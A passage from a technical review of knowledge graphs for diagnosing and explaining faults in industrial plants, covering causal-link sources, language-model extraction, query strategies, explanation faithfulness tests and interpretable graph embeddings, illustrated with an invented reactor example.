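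The 12 readings in this minute need 84 triples. A plant with 300 tags and the same recording interval would add about 18 million triples a day, most of which would record no change. The first public draft of a new edition of the ontology, W3C's *Semantic Sensor Network Ontology* (2025), would reduce the repetition by adding collections of observations, which can state the sensor, the property and the thing observed once for a whole series. The draft marks these terms as provisional until more people have implemented them.

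Most projects keep the readings in a time-series database, which stores and retrieves long series efficiently, and put only a summary in the graph. For this minute, two rules are enough: "record an episode of low coolant flow when FI-102 falls below 12" and "record an episode of high reactor temperature when TI-101 reaches 80". The rules produce two events.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
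| event E-1 | is an episode of | low coolant flow |
| event E-1 | began at | 14:03:20 |
| event E-1 | has readings in | time-series database, FI-102, 14:03:00 to 14:03:50 |
| event E-1 | occurred during | batch B-17 |
| event E-2 | is an episode of | high reactor temperature |
| event E-2 | began at | 14:03:40 |
| event E-2 | has readings in | time-series database, TI-101, 14:03:00 to 14:03:50 |
| event E-2 | occurred during | batch B-17 |

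A program can combine these facts with the causal triples from the earlier table and choose between the two paths to a high temperature. The graph contains an episode of low coolant flow that began 20 seconds before the temperature alarm and no episode of slow stirring, so the path through the coolant valve is the better candidate. An operator who doubts this conclusion can follow the link to the raw trend.

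Two things could still make this answer wrong. If the engineer had set the low-flow limit at 11, event E-1 would not exist, and the program would have no basis for ranking the valve above the agitator. The 20 seconds may also be too short for lost coolant to heat this reactor noticeably. If that takes five minutes, something else caused the rise, and the program can rule the path out only if the graph includes the expected delay.

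Bischof and colleagues divide their graph into a "specified" part, which holds general expert knowledge such as which failures a process can suffer, and an "actual" part, which records what happened to individual castings. They keep sensor signals in a time-series database and use the graph's production records to split the signals by cycle. An engineer can then overlay the cooling-water temperature curves of many cycles, aligned at the start, and spot an unusual one. When the paper was written, the plots arrived once a day, which is useful for finding a slow drift but too late for responding to an upset.

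In *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs*, Krause, Paulheim and colleagues (2024) report lessons from Teaming.AI, a European project that tried human–AI teamwork at factories making injection-moulded parts and wind-turbine components. They recommend admitting data to the graph only if it meets certain criteria, such as helping to interpret other data, triggering a task for a person or a program, or allowing a check against a rule. Bulk readings that meet none of the criteria stay outside, and the graph only lists where to find them. A separate program filters the event streams from the shop floor and combines them into defined events before writing to the graph. Researchers in Ghent have gone further and fed graphs of events into a predictive model.

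### Process order and equipment layout

The layout comes mainly from piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how vessels, pipes, valves and instruments connect. The process order comes from recipes and control programs. Vyas and colleagues also model the operating modes of their small liquid-mixing and bottling plant, because the same reading can be normal while a tank fills and abnormal once it is full.

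A "feeds" link taken from the plant layout is evidence only that two pieces of equipment can affect each other, and doesn't establish which one causes a change in the other. Many effects travel downstream with the material, but a blocked outlet raises the level in the vessel before it, and a controller can carry a disturbance anywhere its signals go.

Layout facts also tend to describe normal operation. A graph of the Ohio refinery that recorded the line to the fuel-gas drum as "carries gas" would have been correct until the 2022 fire, and a program that relied on it would have ruled out the route the naphtha took.

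### Where causal links come from

The causal links do most of the explaining, and no database on the plant holds them ready-made. The six common sources supply rather different things. For the reactor, they might look like this:

| Source | A fact it might supply |
|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | a sticking valve causes low coolant flow |
| Expert interview | after a cleaning cycle, suspect the agitator first |
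| Control logic | if the temperature reaches 90 °C, close the feed valve |
| Operators' recorded adjustments | when the product is too thick, operators raise the temperature setpoint by 2 °C |
| Learning from data | a fall in FI-102 usually comes before a rise in TI-101 |
| Text extraction by a language model | the jacket needs at least one of its two coolant pumps |

Only the entry from the failure analysis is already a causal link. Someone has to interpret the others first, and many errors arise during that step.

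In a **failure mode and effects analysis**, a team lists how each part can fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. The worksheet converts easily to triples, but it usually covers one failure at a time and contains only what the team thought of. If the wording varies between rows, such as "loss of cooling" in one and "low coolant flow" in another, software will create two nodes, and a path from a valve to an alarm will break between them.

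Bischof and colleagues found that their manufacturer's documents made little sense without an expert to explain them, so they held workshops where staff traced each quality defect to its root causes and attached known remedies. The resulting network was so tangled that they had to divide it into compartments to keep an overview. For each failure that is visible in the data, the experts also defined a metric that shows whether it has occurred. This is valuable because an operator can test the link when a problem arises instead of taking it on trust.

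Vyas and colleagues write each fault once, as a template, and software copies it to every matching item. A template for "valve stuck closed", with its symptoms, causes and remedy, serves every valve on the plant. This saves a lot of typing, but any mistake in the template is copied to every valve, including any whose design makes that fault impossible.

**Interviews.** For *Towards Actionable Ishikawa Diagrams*, Fleiner, Vandevelde and Vennekens worked with a textile manufacturer on five faults in knitted fabric. They interviewed two experts for an hour each, through a translator, and identified 31 cause-and-effect links. To weight these links, eight experienced knitters estimated how often each cause occurs, in a survey that took each of them about 90 minutes, or 12 hours in total. The researchers still considered the result too small to support knitters in production.

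The company already ran workshops in which staff repeatedly asked why a fault occurred. Knitters tended to name only direct causes, and people on other shifts could not contribute. For the reactor, such a workshop might yield "low coolant flow causes high temperature" and stop, so every path would end at a symptom. The reasoning software also could not handle probabilities, so Fleiner and colleagues removed links weighted below a chosen frequency before they used it. Such a cut-off would hide rare causes, which an operator is least likely to remember.

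Control logic is the most exact source because the plant's controllers run it, but it describes how the controllers respond to the process and leaves out the physics. In the reactor, the control link from the temperature to the coolant valve and the physical link from the valve back to the temperature form a loop. A program tracing the causes of a high temperature may keep going around this loop, or wrongly identify the valve's opening as the cause, if it doesn't distinguish physical effects from control actions. Logic diagrams can also be out of date, for instance when someone has bypassed an interlock for maintenance and not restored it.

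Experienced operators often cannot put what they know into words. Nordsieck (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *Data-Based Knowledge Extraction and Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Parametrisation Processes in Manufacturing* that interviews take time and specialist staff and rarely produce numbers. An expert will readily say "raise the temperature a bit", but a graph needs to record the amount. Nordsieck's method starts from the recorded changes that operators make to machine settings when quality drops. It adds short questions to the operator, asked when the workload is relatively low, and derives rules that can include amounts.

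A record of an adjustment shows what an operator did, which may not be what solved the problem. Operators often change several settings at once. Nordsieck describes plastic extrusion lines up to 100 metres long, where a change affects the product only after a delay, so a rule can easily link the effect to the wrong adjustment. The data also includes few bad products because manufacturers have tuned these processes for years, and the faults that most need explaining have the fewest examples.

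**Learning from data.** Algorithms that estimate which signal drives which, such as those dos Santos and colleagues ran after SHAP, can produce links that nobody thought of, but also false ones. If the cooling water and the feed both warm up on hot afternoons and the plant does not record the weather, an algorithm may infer that one heats the other. Time lags and control loops also cause errors here, as they do in attribution methods.

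Krause and colleagues discuss a different kind of learning, in which a model uses patterns in the existing triples to predict missing ones. If most valves in the graph have a link to "can develop sticking", the model will predict the same link for a valve that lacks it. The prediction may well be right, but nothing in that valve's own history supports it. An engineer should label it as a prediction in the graph so that an operator does not mistake it for an established fact.

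**Text extraction.** *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026), published in August, is the most carefully measured example. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to build a logic model of an emergency cooling system at a now-closed nuclear reactor in Connecticut. The documentation was too long for GPT-4o to read at once, so their software split it into short passages and supplied the ten most relevant at each step. GPT-4o worked down through five layers, from the system's goal through functions and subfunctions to components and the conditions each component must meet. Software checked the format of each answer before adding anything to the graph.

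They did this five times and compared each result with a reference model. The goals, functions and subfunctions matched exactly every time. Each run missed one to three components and two to six conditions, and the scores imply totals of roughly 100 components and more than 200 conditions. The software did worst on the layer that connects subfunctions to components, where it recovered 95% to 98% of the links and chose the right logical connection, "and" or "or", in 89% to 96% of cases.

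Those figures are high, but the remaining errors are serious. If the reactor needs both of its coolant pumps but the graph records that either is enough, a program searching the graph will report that cooling is intact when one pump fails. The opposite error would raise a false alarm. In this system the language model only interprets the user's question and selects a search tool. The search then follows the graph exactly, so any wrong link it uses will affect the diagnosis.

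Higher accuracy also took more computing time. Processing one element per request instead of five raised the overall score from 89.0 to 90.4 out of 100, but increased the number of requests from 32 to 158. Marandi and colleagues tested only one language model, so it is unclear how much a newer one would improve on this.

### Checking the result

Some checks test only whether the graph is well formed. The sensor ontology's rule that an observation has exactly one sensor does not catch a missing sensor. Ontology software allows for incomplete graphs, so it infers that an unrecorded sensor exists and reports no error. If an observation has two sensors, the software may infer that they are one device with two names. To catch such mistakes, engineers write separate validation rules in SHACL, a W3C language for this purpose.

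Vyas and colleagues then used their graph to generate a cause-and-effect table, which engineers use to set out which protective action follows which fault. Its 15 rows covered eight faults on eight pieces of equipment, with six different actions. GPT-4o mini, a smaller language model, then rewrote each row as a sentence for operators and as a formal rule, under instructions not to invent tags, limits or equipment. Automatic checks showed that every rule had valid syntax and used only names from the graph, and that no two rules gave contradictory commands.

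These results show that the table agrees with the graph, but they are weak evidence that it agrees with the plant. The reported coverage was complete, but only for faults that somebody had already entered. If a template gave the wrong cause for a stuck valve, all 15 rows would still pass. The workflow includes expert review, but the published results contain no measure of how many errors it would find and no comparison with a table that engineers wrote by hand.

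Marandi and colleagues' comparison with a reference model is a stronger test because it can reveal missing or wrong links. However, somebody must first build the reference model, which is the work the method is meant to save. Marandi and colleagues also acknowledge that two models with similar structure can behave differently. They think a better comparison would include the combinations of component failures that disable the system in each model.

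A plant can run an easier test on its own history. Engineers could take 20 past upsets with a known root cause, search the graph from the first alarm in each, and count how often the true cause appears on a path and how many wrong causes appear with it. Neither Vyas and colleagues nor Marandi and colleagues report such a test. It would favour faults that have already happened, but it would measure how well the graph helps an operator find the root cause.

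### Cost and upkeep

Few published estimates exist of the work involved. Marandi and colleagues estimate, from limited experience and without measuring it, that experts need several months to build a logic model of a complex system by hand and a few days with their method. They don't estimate how long experts need to review the result, though they say this review remains necessary. Krause and colleagues advise against one large graph for the whole factory because it needs a big investment before it returns anything. They prefer to build a small graph for each use and connect the graphs through shared core concepts. Meyers and colleagues likewise required that a company can get value from the framework before it has modelled everything.

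Engineers keep replacing valves, altering recipes and moving instruments after the graph is built, and the graph is then wrong until someone corrects it. Vyas and colleagues generate their table, operator texts and rules from a single graph, so one correction updates all three, which is better than updating three documents separately. Someone still has to make that correction. Plants that handle hazardous materials generally have a formal review of every modification, and updating the graph would naturally be a step in that review. The process engineer would be responsible for causal links and the instrument technician for tags, and operators would need an easy way to report a path that looks wrong.

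Changing a process can also make old records invalid. Krause and colleagues looked at graphs that define a production process through strict ontology rules. Suppose the rules give each batch exactly one cooling step, and engineers then add a second. Once they update the rules, all earlier batches violate them, even though nothing was wrong with those batches. The alternative is to store each version of the process as ordinary data and link every batch to the version it followed. This handles change better, but the software no longer automatically checks that a batch is logically consistent with its process.

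New products can undermine a graph even when the equipment stays the same. The knitting experts in the study by Fleiner and colleagues saw this as the main threat, because new fabrics may behave in ways that contradict the causes recorded in the graph.

An operator cannot see from the path on the screen that a link is out of date. If maintenance staff reroute the reactor's coolant through a new valve, V-103, and nobody updates the graph, the path shown when the flow next drops will still lead from the high temperature to V-102. The path looks as plausible as it did when it was correct, so the operator sends a worker to a valve that no longer carries coolant.

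How much harm this does depends on how the graph is used. If the graph produces the diagnosis, the path accurately shows the faulty reasoning, and an operator who remembers the new pipework can spot the mistake. The mistake is harder to spot when the graph only explains a black-box classifier. Engineers may retrain the classifier on recent data and so correct its output, while the explanation still comes from the old layout. The operator may then reject a correct prediction because the reason given for it is false.

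A simple precaution is to store the source of every causal link and the date someone last confirmed it, and to show both beside the path. An operator who reads "V-102 can stick (failure analysis, last checked 2019)" has a reason to ask whether anything has changed since.

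## Linking a model's attributions to plant knowledge

The least disruptive way to use a plant's knowledge graph is to leave the black-box model unchanged and attach the graph to its output. The model flags an event, an attribution method scores the tags behind it, and a query follows the graph from the highest-scoring tags to a component, a likely cause and a remedy. The query is included because a detector can learn from normal data alone, but finding the root cause of a failure is much harder than detecting a problem, as *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) points out.

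### From the top tag to the valve

In the invented reactor example, the model raises an alarm for a batch that is likely to be off-specification. The Shapley values rank reactor temperature (TI-101) above coolant flow (FI-102), although the temperature is only a symptom.

The query starts at TI-101 and finds the same two paths, back to the coolant valve, V-102, and to the agitator, A-1. The next tag on the list, FI-102, is relevant only to the valve's path, so the program ranks the valve first. The graph needs one more triple for the program to suggest a remedy, such as "valve sticking *has remedy* open the bypass and free the valve". The screen could then read: "High risk of off-specification batch. Main signals: reactor temperature high, coolant flow low. Likely cause: V-102 sticking. Open the bypass and send someone to the valve."

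The attributions narrow several hundred tags to two, and the graph gives the direction of cause, so it no longer matters that temperature outranks flow. The weak point is passing tags from the attributions to the graph, because a query returns a clear path from any starting tag, even a wrong one. Fung and colleagues found that the top-ranked tag was usually not the altered one.

### A trial on a model factory

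*Combining informed data-driven anomaly detection with knowledge graphs for root cause analysis* (Klein, Malburg and Bergmann, 2025) reports the fullest test of this design. The test used a small working model of a factory, with a sorting line, two processing stations, a gripper robot and a high-bay warehouse. Its sensors and actuators produced 61 data streams. The researchers injected faults such as air leaks, vibrating conveyor motors and false signals from light barriers, and labelled them with 28 classes. They cut the recordings into four-second windows and trained the detectors only on normal windows.

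The graph is based on a failure mode and effects analysis. One chain in it starts at a vibration sensor on a conveyor motor. Stronger vibration is a symptom of a motor too weak to drive the belt. A worn bearing is a possible cause of this weakness, and slow or failed transport is its effect.

Klein and colleagues compared two kinds of deep anomaly detector, each with and without knowledge from the graph. The first, an existing design called MSCRED, turns each window into grids of correlations between pairs of streams and learns to rebuild the grids for normal operation. It counts a badly rebuilt grid as an anomaly. For the graph version, the researchers blanked out every pair of streams that the graph does not connect. The second, a Siamese network, passes two windows through identical copies of one network and learns to place normal windows close together. It counts a window that lands far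 from every normal one as an anomaly. Its graph version received a numerical description of each stream's place in the graph and could combine only streams that the graph links.

The Siamese network with graph knowledge detected anomalies best. Plain MSCRED missed about 90% of them and did worse than much simpler methods, apparently because it had learned to reconstruct faulty windows as well as normal ones. Adding graph knowledge improved MSCRED, and because nothing else changed, the improvement can be attributed to the graph. The graph's effect is harder to isolate in the Siamese network, because the version with graph knowledge also had a different internal structure.

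To find the streams responsible for an alarm, the researchers used a counterfactual method with the Siamese networks. The software retrieves the most similar normal window and copies its streams into the abnormal window, one at a time. If copying a stream makes the window more normal by the network's measure, that stream is a suspect. The software then replaces all the suspects at once, finds a new normal neighbour and repeats the comparison. For 25% of the anomalies caught by the Siamese network with graph knowledge, the top-ranked stream was one that an expert had marked as relevant. That is far better than chance with 61 streams, but the top stream was still usually not one the expert had marked.

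The researchers then tried three ways of querying the graph. The table shows what each would return for the reactor and how well it worked on the model factory.

| Query strategy | On the reactor, with TI-101 and FI-102 flagged | On the model factory |
|---|---|---|
| Take one stream at a time, highest score first | Valve sticking and slow stirring from TI-101, then valve sticking from FI-102 | Shortest lists: at best 8.9 suggested labels for each correct one |
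| Look for faults that several streams share | Valve sticking only | More queries and no shorter lists |
| Return every fault in the same workstation | Every fault recorded for the reactor and its cooling | Right label for over 90% of detected anomalies, but long lists |

Klein and colleagues expected the shared-fault query to perform best, as it does on the reactor. It failed because the lists of suspected streams included too many that were unrelated to the fault, and one unrelated stream is enough to spoil a combination. When they supplied a perfect list, the shared-fault query did slightly better than the others.

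Two checks then roughly halved the number of suggestions by keeping a fault only if the component was running at the time and the symptom recorded in the graph was present in the data. With them, the best combination found the right label or component for 60% of the detected anomalies. It suggested 4.1 labels for each correct label, or 2.3 components for each correct component. Trying the 28 labels at random would take about 14 attempts. Detection and diagnosis together took about two seconds.

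These results are useful for a maintenance worker, who could check two or three components in a few minutes, but they were obtained under favourable conditions. Klein and colleagues ran the diagnosis only on anomalies that the detector had correctly caught, so the 60% leaves out missed faults and false alarms. They wrote the graph around the same 28 faults they injected, so every true cause was in it. Faults in a toy factory also appear within seconds, while those in a chemical plant may take an hour to spread.

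One test used an incomplete graph. The graph held nearly 5,600 logical statements, and deleting about 30 relevant ones made the exact query miss some faults even with a perfect list of streams. Two methods based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers standing for the items in the graph, performed better. One estimated how likely a missing link was to be true, and the other compared the flagged streams with a stored set for each fault. In the best cases they needed about half as many suggestions as an exact query backed up by random guessing. With these methods, however, a path may contain a link that nobody recorded, and an operator should be able to see which one it is.

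### Letting each finding choose the next check

The factory trial used the graph only after the detector had finished. *A Domain-Agnostic Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Multimodal Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection* (Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller, 2025), also from DFKI, uses a knowledge graph to choose which components to check. An error code leads to a prioritized list of suspect components. The system records a signal from each suspect, and a neural network trained for that component classifies it as normal or abnormal. If the signal is abnormal, the system uses the graph to find other components that could have caused the abnormality and checks those next. It stops following a branch when the signal is normal. A person inspects components that no sensor can cover.

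After a high-temperature alarm on the reactor, the system would check the coolant flow and the agitator as possible causes. If the agitator's signal is normal but the flow signal is abnormal, the system stops following the agitator branch and tests the valve, which can reduce the flow. If the valve's signal is also abnormal, and nothing further upstream is, the fault path runs from valve V-102 to low flow to high temperature. Each network also produces a heatmap showing which part of the signal influenced it most, so a person can judge whether that part is a sensible basis for the result.

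The researchers had already applied the method to cars, for example to the battery voltage while an engine starts. For the 2025 paper, they generated 4,000 artificial diagnosis problems with 129 components each and simulated the neural networks as classifiers of a given accuracy. With perfect classifiers, the system solved every problem completely, which shows that the search itself works.

The system's results fell quickly with weaker classifiers. With one faulty component, at most about six links per component and classifiers that were 95% to 99% accurate, it recovered 94% of the true fault paths on average. With about a dozen faulty components, up to about 25 links each and accuracies of 90% to 95%, it recovered 19%. Compounding errors explain much of this drop. If each check is right 95% of the time, ten independent checks are all right about 60% of the time, and twenty are all right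 about 36% of the time.

The classifiers degraded the results mostly by marking healthy components as faulty. The system still found at least 85% of the true links between faulty components in every setting, but it also produced many false ones. In one problem with 35 true fault paths, it generated nearly 10,000 paths and ran for 47 minutes. Marking a faulty component as normal is rarer but worse, because the search stops on that branch and can miss every fault behind it.

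Bohne and colleagues simulated people who answered at once and accepted every suggestion, so the tests do not show whether a person would catch these errors. In a real plant, an operator who saw the agitator running normally could overrule a wrong classification before it set off further checks.

A team led by Penn State is building something similar for American manufacturers, with funding from the US Department of Energy. According to Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, published on 16 November 2026, neural networks will check welds at a Pennsylvania company for cracks, pores and other defects. A knowledge graph of welding rules will then trace a defect such as porosity to a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast, and suggest a new setting for the welder to check. The other case, with General Motors, is assembly-line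 rebalancing, which redistributes work between stations. The team is still building and testing both systems, and the announcement contains no results. The planned before-and-after measurements cover only workshops' energy use, so they would not show whether the explanations help welders.

### Storing the explanation and the reaction to it

A graph can also store a model's explanations. *XAI-KG* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal, puts forecasts, explanations, suggested decisions and user feedback into one graph. It was applied to demand forecasting, so the user was a planner and not an operator. Each forecast had LIME scores for its inputs, an explanation based on those scores and a set of possible actions. Three years of daily shipments and one month of forecasts produced a graph of about 81,000 nodes. The feedback was synthetic because the researchers had not yet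 collected any from users. The work therefore shows that one graph can store these things together, but not whether anyone would learn from them.

The idea suits a control room well. If the graph stores each rejection with its alarm and path, and the reactor's operators keep rejecting the path to V-102, an engineer can see which link is causing the problem. The engineer might then discover that somebody rerouted the coolant through V-103. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) describes a wider system for the same planning task, with a voice interface and a graph that stores feedback and new knowledge.

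In *Semantic XAI for contextualized demand forecasting explanations*, Rožanec and Mladenić (2021), from the same group, used graphs to replace the model's inputs with broader concepts in explanations, so that a planner might read "economic context" instead of the name of a particular index. They did this partly to keep the model's details confidential, and proposed letting developers see the underlying inputs. A planner who sees only the broad concept cannot tell which index the model relied on, or whether it was a sensible one.

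In a follow-up, *Enriching Artificial Intelligence Explanations with Knowledge Fragments*, Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2022) added news stories, descriptions of public datasets and entries from Google's Knowledge Graph to the forecasts for 56 products over three months. About 95% of the news stories were relevant to the model's inputs, compared with 76% of the Google entries ranked first and 46% of those in the top three, which included banks and the names of economists. The software that matched keywords to concepts wrongly linked "Purchasing Managers' Index", a survey of business activity, to managers in Gaelic games.

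An absurd match like that does little harm, because a planner can see that it is wrong. A relevant match is riskier, because a story placed beside the forecast looks like a reason for it even if it had no effect. The precision figures measure whether a story concerns the same subject as one of the model's inputs, so a story about falling car sales can count as a correct match without having affected the forecast.

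### A path that is true of the plant and false of the model

The same problem is the main objection to this design. For example, the reactor's fault classifier might output "valve sticking" because the incoming cooling water is warm, as it was during most valve faults in its training data. The warm water is a proxy that happened to accompany the fault. A path from V-102 to the high temperature may then describe the plant correctly but give the wrong reason for the classifier's output.

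Klein and colleagues found something similar when they let their detector's Siamese network learn links between streams without restricting it to those in the graph. It detected anomalies about as well as before, but its links were scattered across the factory and many had no obvious causal basis, while the graph's links mostly joined neighbouring parts. The researchers concluded that the unrestricted network was learning coincidences, which detection scores would not have revealed. If the same graph query were used to explain both versions, an operator would get equally sensible paths for each.

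Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues (2022), in *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods*, trained a neural network on a graph of a small industrial system with a conveyor belt, a camera, a controller and the computers attached to them. The network learned normal activity and raised alerts on unusual events, such as a program reading data it had never used before. Separate software learned readable rules from the network's outputs and the system's ontology, and the researchers used those rules to explain the alerts. They then estimated which parts of the graph had influenced each alert and checked whether its rule overlapped with those parts.

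Of 105 alerts, 64 were genuine. A rule fitted each of these 64, but only 39 of the rules overlapped with what had influenced the network. For network scans, in which a computer probes many others, 4 of 18 did. So about four in ten genuine alerts had an explanation that fitted the event but, as far as the researchers could measure, was unrelated to how the network had detected it. The estimate of influence comes from an explanation method and may be wrong in some cases, but the test was lenient because any overlap counted.

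### Changing the input and watching the output

An engineer can test for this without opening the model. The test is to change the readings named in the explanation, run the model again and see whether the output moves. For the reactor's fault classifier, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Readings given to the classifier | Probability of "valve sticking" |
|---|---|
| As recorded at the alarm | 0.92 |
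| Coolant flow and reactor temperature reset to normal | 0.89 |
| Only the incoming cooling water changed, from 24 °C to 8 °C | 0.15 |

The path includes the coolant flow and the reactor temperature, but resetting both barely changes the classifier's output. Changing the water temperature, which is not on the path, nearly removes the diagnosis. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, and the engineer also learns that the classifier may miss sticking valves in winter.

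Correlated tags can distort this test just as they distort attributions, so it is better to replace the whole group of related readings with values from a real period of normal operation than to reset one tag alone. The engineer should also reset the tags on the path both separately and together, across many past alarms, and compare the effect with that of resetting an equal number of randomly chosen tags. If the path is faithful, resetting its tags should change the output much more than resetting the random ones.

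Klein and colleagues' counterfactual method performs a version of this test on every alarm, because it ranks streams by what happens when the software replaces them. This gives some reason to think its list of suspect streams is faithful to the model. The same reason doesn't extend to the rest of the explanation, because the arrows in the path come from the graph, and the test can show that the model relied on flow and temperature but not that it treated one as the cause of the other.

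### When the plant's cause is enough

An operator could reasonably reply that whether the path matches the classifier's reasoning is the engineer's problem. During an upset, the operator has to restore cooling, and "V-102 is sticking" is more useful than an exact account of that reasoning. The reply is strongest for an anomaly detector, which reports only that something is abnormal. The detector does not identify a cause, so the path cannot misreport one. The path is a separate diagnosis and should be judged by how often it is correct.

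The reply depends on the alarm being genuine and on the operator being able to check the cause in time, for example by comparing the valve's position with its setting. It fails when the operator uses the explanation to decide whether to believe the alarm. A graph can supply a path for almost any tag, so a false alarm will often come with an explanation as convincing as a true one's. In the Siemens study, rules fitted 14 of the 41 false alerts. Hiding the other 27, which had no explanation, would have saved the analysts a lot of work without losing a genuine alert. Hiding every alert whose rule did not overlap with the network's own influences would have cut the false alerts to 3, but it would also have hidden 25 genuine ones. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest using the overlap to decide which alerts to look at first, which seems safer.

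A graph query triggered by the classifier also fails when conditions change. In winter, the classifier may not detect that the valve is sticking, so the query does not run and no path appears. Only an explanation of the model itself could warn the operator beforehand.

A simple precaution is to show the readings that the model responded to on one line of the screen and the causes that the plant's records connect with those readings on another. An operator who sees "model responded to: cooling-water temperature" above "possible cause: V-102 sticking" can then notice that the two do not match. When a model's output moves a valve directly, no operator is there to notice the mismatch, so engineers need to run the test before they connect the model.

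## Feeding graph knowledge into the predictive model

When a knowledge graph supplies part of a model's input, an explanation of the model can point to facts the model actually received. Software must first convert the graph's triples into numbers, usually an embedding for each node. Whether people can understand the explanation depends largely on the choice of embedding.

### Why most embeddings cannot be read

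TransE, an early and influential method, gives every node and every relation a vector, which is a list of numbers of a fixed length. It adjusts these numbers until, for each triple, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands close to the object's vector. For a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*), the remaining gap is:

$$\lVert \mathbf{v}_s + \mathbf{v}_r - \mathbf{v}_o \rVert$$

Training makes the gap small for true triples and large for false ones. Suppose each vector has two numbers, although real ones have dozens or hundreds. The triple "valve sticking causes low coolant flow" has a gap of zero if valve sticking is (0.2, 0.5), *causes* is (0.6, −0.1) and low coolant flow is (0.8, 0.4), because the first two vectors add up to the third.

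Rotating every vector by a quarter turn changes valve sticking to (−0.5, 0.2), *causes* to (0.1, 0.6) and low coolant flow to (−0.4, 0.8). The triple still fits perfectly, and so does every triple that fitted before. The first number in a vector therefore can't stand for a property such as "concerns cooling", because a rotation changes it without changing anything the method has learned. SHAP would still run on a model that used these vectors, but the operator would read something like "number 1 of low coolant flow raised the risk by 0.2".

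TransE can also make it harder to distinguish causes that operators need to tell apart. In the reactor graph, low coolant flow and slow stirring both cause a high temperature. TransE can fit both triples exactly only if the two causes have the same vector, so training pulls their vectors together.

RDF2Vec takes random walks through the graph, treats each walk as a sentence, and applies a language-processing technique that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. *Knowledge graph embedding for data mining* (Portisch et al., 2022) contrasts embeddings for data mining, such as RDF2Vec, with those for predicting missing links, such as TransE. The numbers in RDF2Vec's vectors are no easier to interpret than those in TransE's.

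Embedding vectors can preserve the structure of operators' knowledge even when people cannot read them. In *Towards Models of Conceptual and Procedural Operator Knowledge*, Nordsieck, Heider and colleagues encoded operators' rules for 3D printing, such as "if this defect appears, change that setting by this amount", in a graph of 13 quality characteristics and 46 machine settings. They embedded the graph with TransH, a relative of TransE that lets two causes of the same effect keep different vectors. On average, 2.85 of the three quality characteristics closest to a given one in the graph were also among the three closest in the embedding. They did not test whether the vectors improve a prediction. An operator could not read settings from a vector, because its 46 numbers do not correspond to the 46 settings.

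### A table whose columns are graph paths

In *Explainable Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Industrial Process Monitoring & Control*, Weyns, Blyau and colleagues (2025) compared 12 embedding methods to find one suited to industrial data. They rated only SimplE as interpretable, and it cannot take in sensor readings. They therefore combined two methods, TALK and INK, that some of them had helped to develop.

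*TALK* (Steenwinckel, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2023) arranges the graph around events, which are the moments at which the model should make a forecast. Each event links to the previous event and to a set of states, and each state links to observations. The layout was designed to recognise people's activities from sensor data. In a factory, the states can hold the recipe, the current phase of a reaction or the condition of the cooling system. The links between events run only backwards in time, so a forecast cannot use later readings.

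For the invented reactor, take three events 20 seconds apart, using readings from the minute of data shown earlier. The second event, at 14:03:20, has these triples for its coolant flow:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| event 2 | has previous event | event 1 |
| event 2 | has cooling state | cooling state 2 |
| cooling state 2 | has flow reading | reading 2 |
| reading 2 | has value | 11.8 |
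| reading 2 | has range | low |

The temperature hangs from a "reactor state" in the same way. The last triple holds expert knowledge, because it applies the engineer's low-flow limit.

INK then starts at each event and follows every path outwards to a chosen depth, counted in links. It writes down the relations along the path and the value at the end, but skips the names of the nodes in between. This matters because "cooling state 2" belongs only to event 2. If INK kept that name, every event would have its own private columns and no model could compare them. With a depth of four, the result includes these columns:

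| Event | cooling state → flow reading → value | cooling state → flow reading → range = low | reactor state → temperature reading → value | previous event → cooling state → flow reading → value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14:03:00) | 12.6 | 0 | 79.4 | (empty) |
| 2 (14:03:20) | 11.8 | 1 | 79.6 | 12.6 |
| 3 (14:03:40) | 11.4 | 1 | 80.0 | 11.8 |

Each row is the embedding of one event, and each column heading is a human-readable path through the graph. Measured quantities keep their values, while categories become 1 or 0. This step involves no training.

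An earlier version of this idea, described in *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases* (2018), gives each type of path between two nodes its own column, with a 1 if the path exists, and passes the columns to a simple classifier. Making the features readable does not seem to reduce accuracy much. According to the survey *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024), INK performs about as well as RDF2Vec and a leading neural-network method, though the comparison used general classification tasks, not plant data.

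The table grows quickly with depth. If each node has ten outgoing links, there are about 1,000 paths of depth three and 10,000 of depth four. Looking further back in time also takes more depth. If the reactor takes five minutes to heat up after losing coolant, the relevant flow reading is 15 events back, and reaching it takes a depth of 18.

Some facts in the graph don't help a model that learns from such a table. If an engineer adds the triple "low coolant flow *has possible cause* valve sticking" and INK turns it into a column, that column is 1 whenever the flow is low and 0 otherwise, so it duplicates the "range = low" column. A fact that holds for every such event adds no information to the table, however useful it is to an operator. Facts help the forecast when they differ from row to row, such as the grade of raw material in each batch, or when they group things that the data treats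 as unrelated.

Weyns and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees on these tables with the CatBoost software, which builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. These trees accept numbers, categories and empty cells in the same table. They can also ignore a useless column, so a wrong link in the graph does less direct damage here than in a search for root causes. However, the set of columns is fixed during training. If engineers later add a new kind of fault to the graph, the model discards the new column until someone retrains it.

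### Forecasting the viscosity of fabric softener

Procter & Gamble (P&G) supplied records of 547 experiments with liquid fabric softener. Staff stored each product and measured its viscosity by hand on eight days, from day 0 to day 180. A good viscosity forecast would let the company judge sooner whether a new formula will stay stable on the shelf. It would serve product developers, who have weeks to decide, rather than operators, who have minutes.

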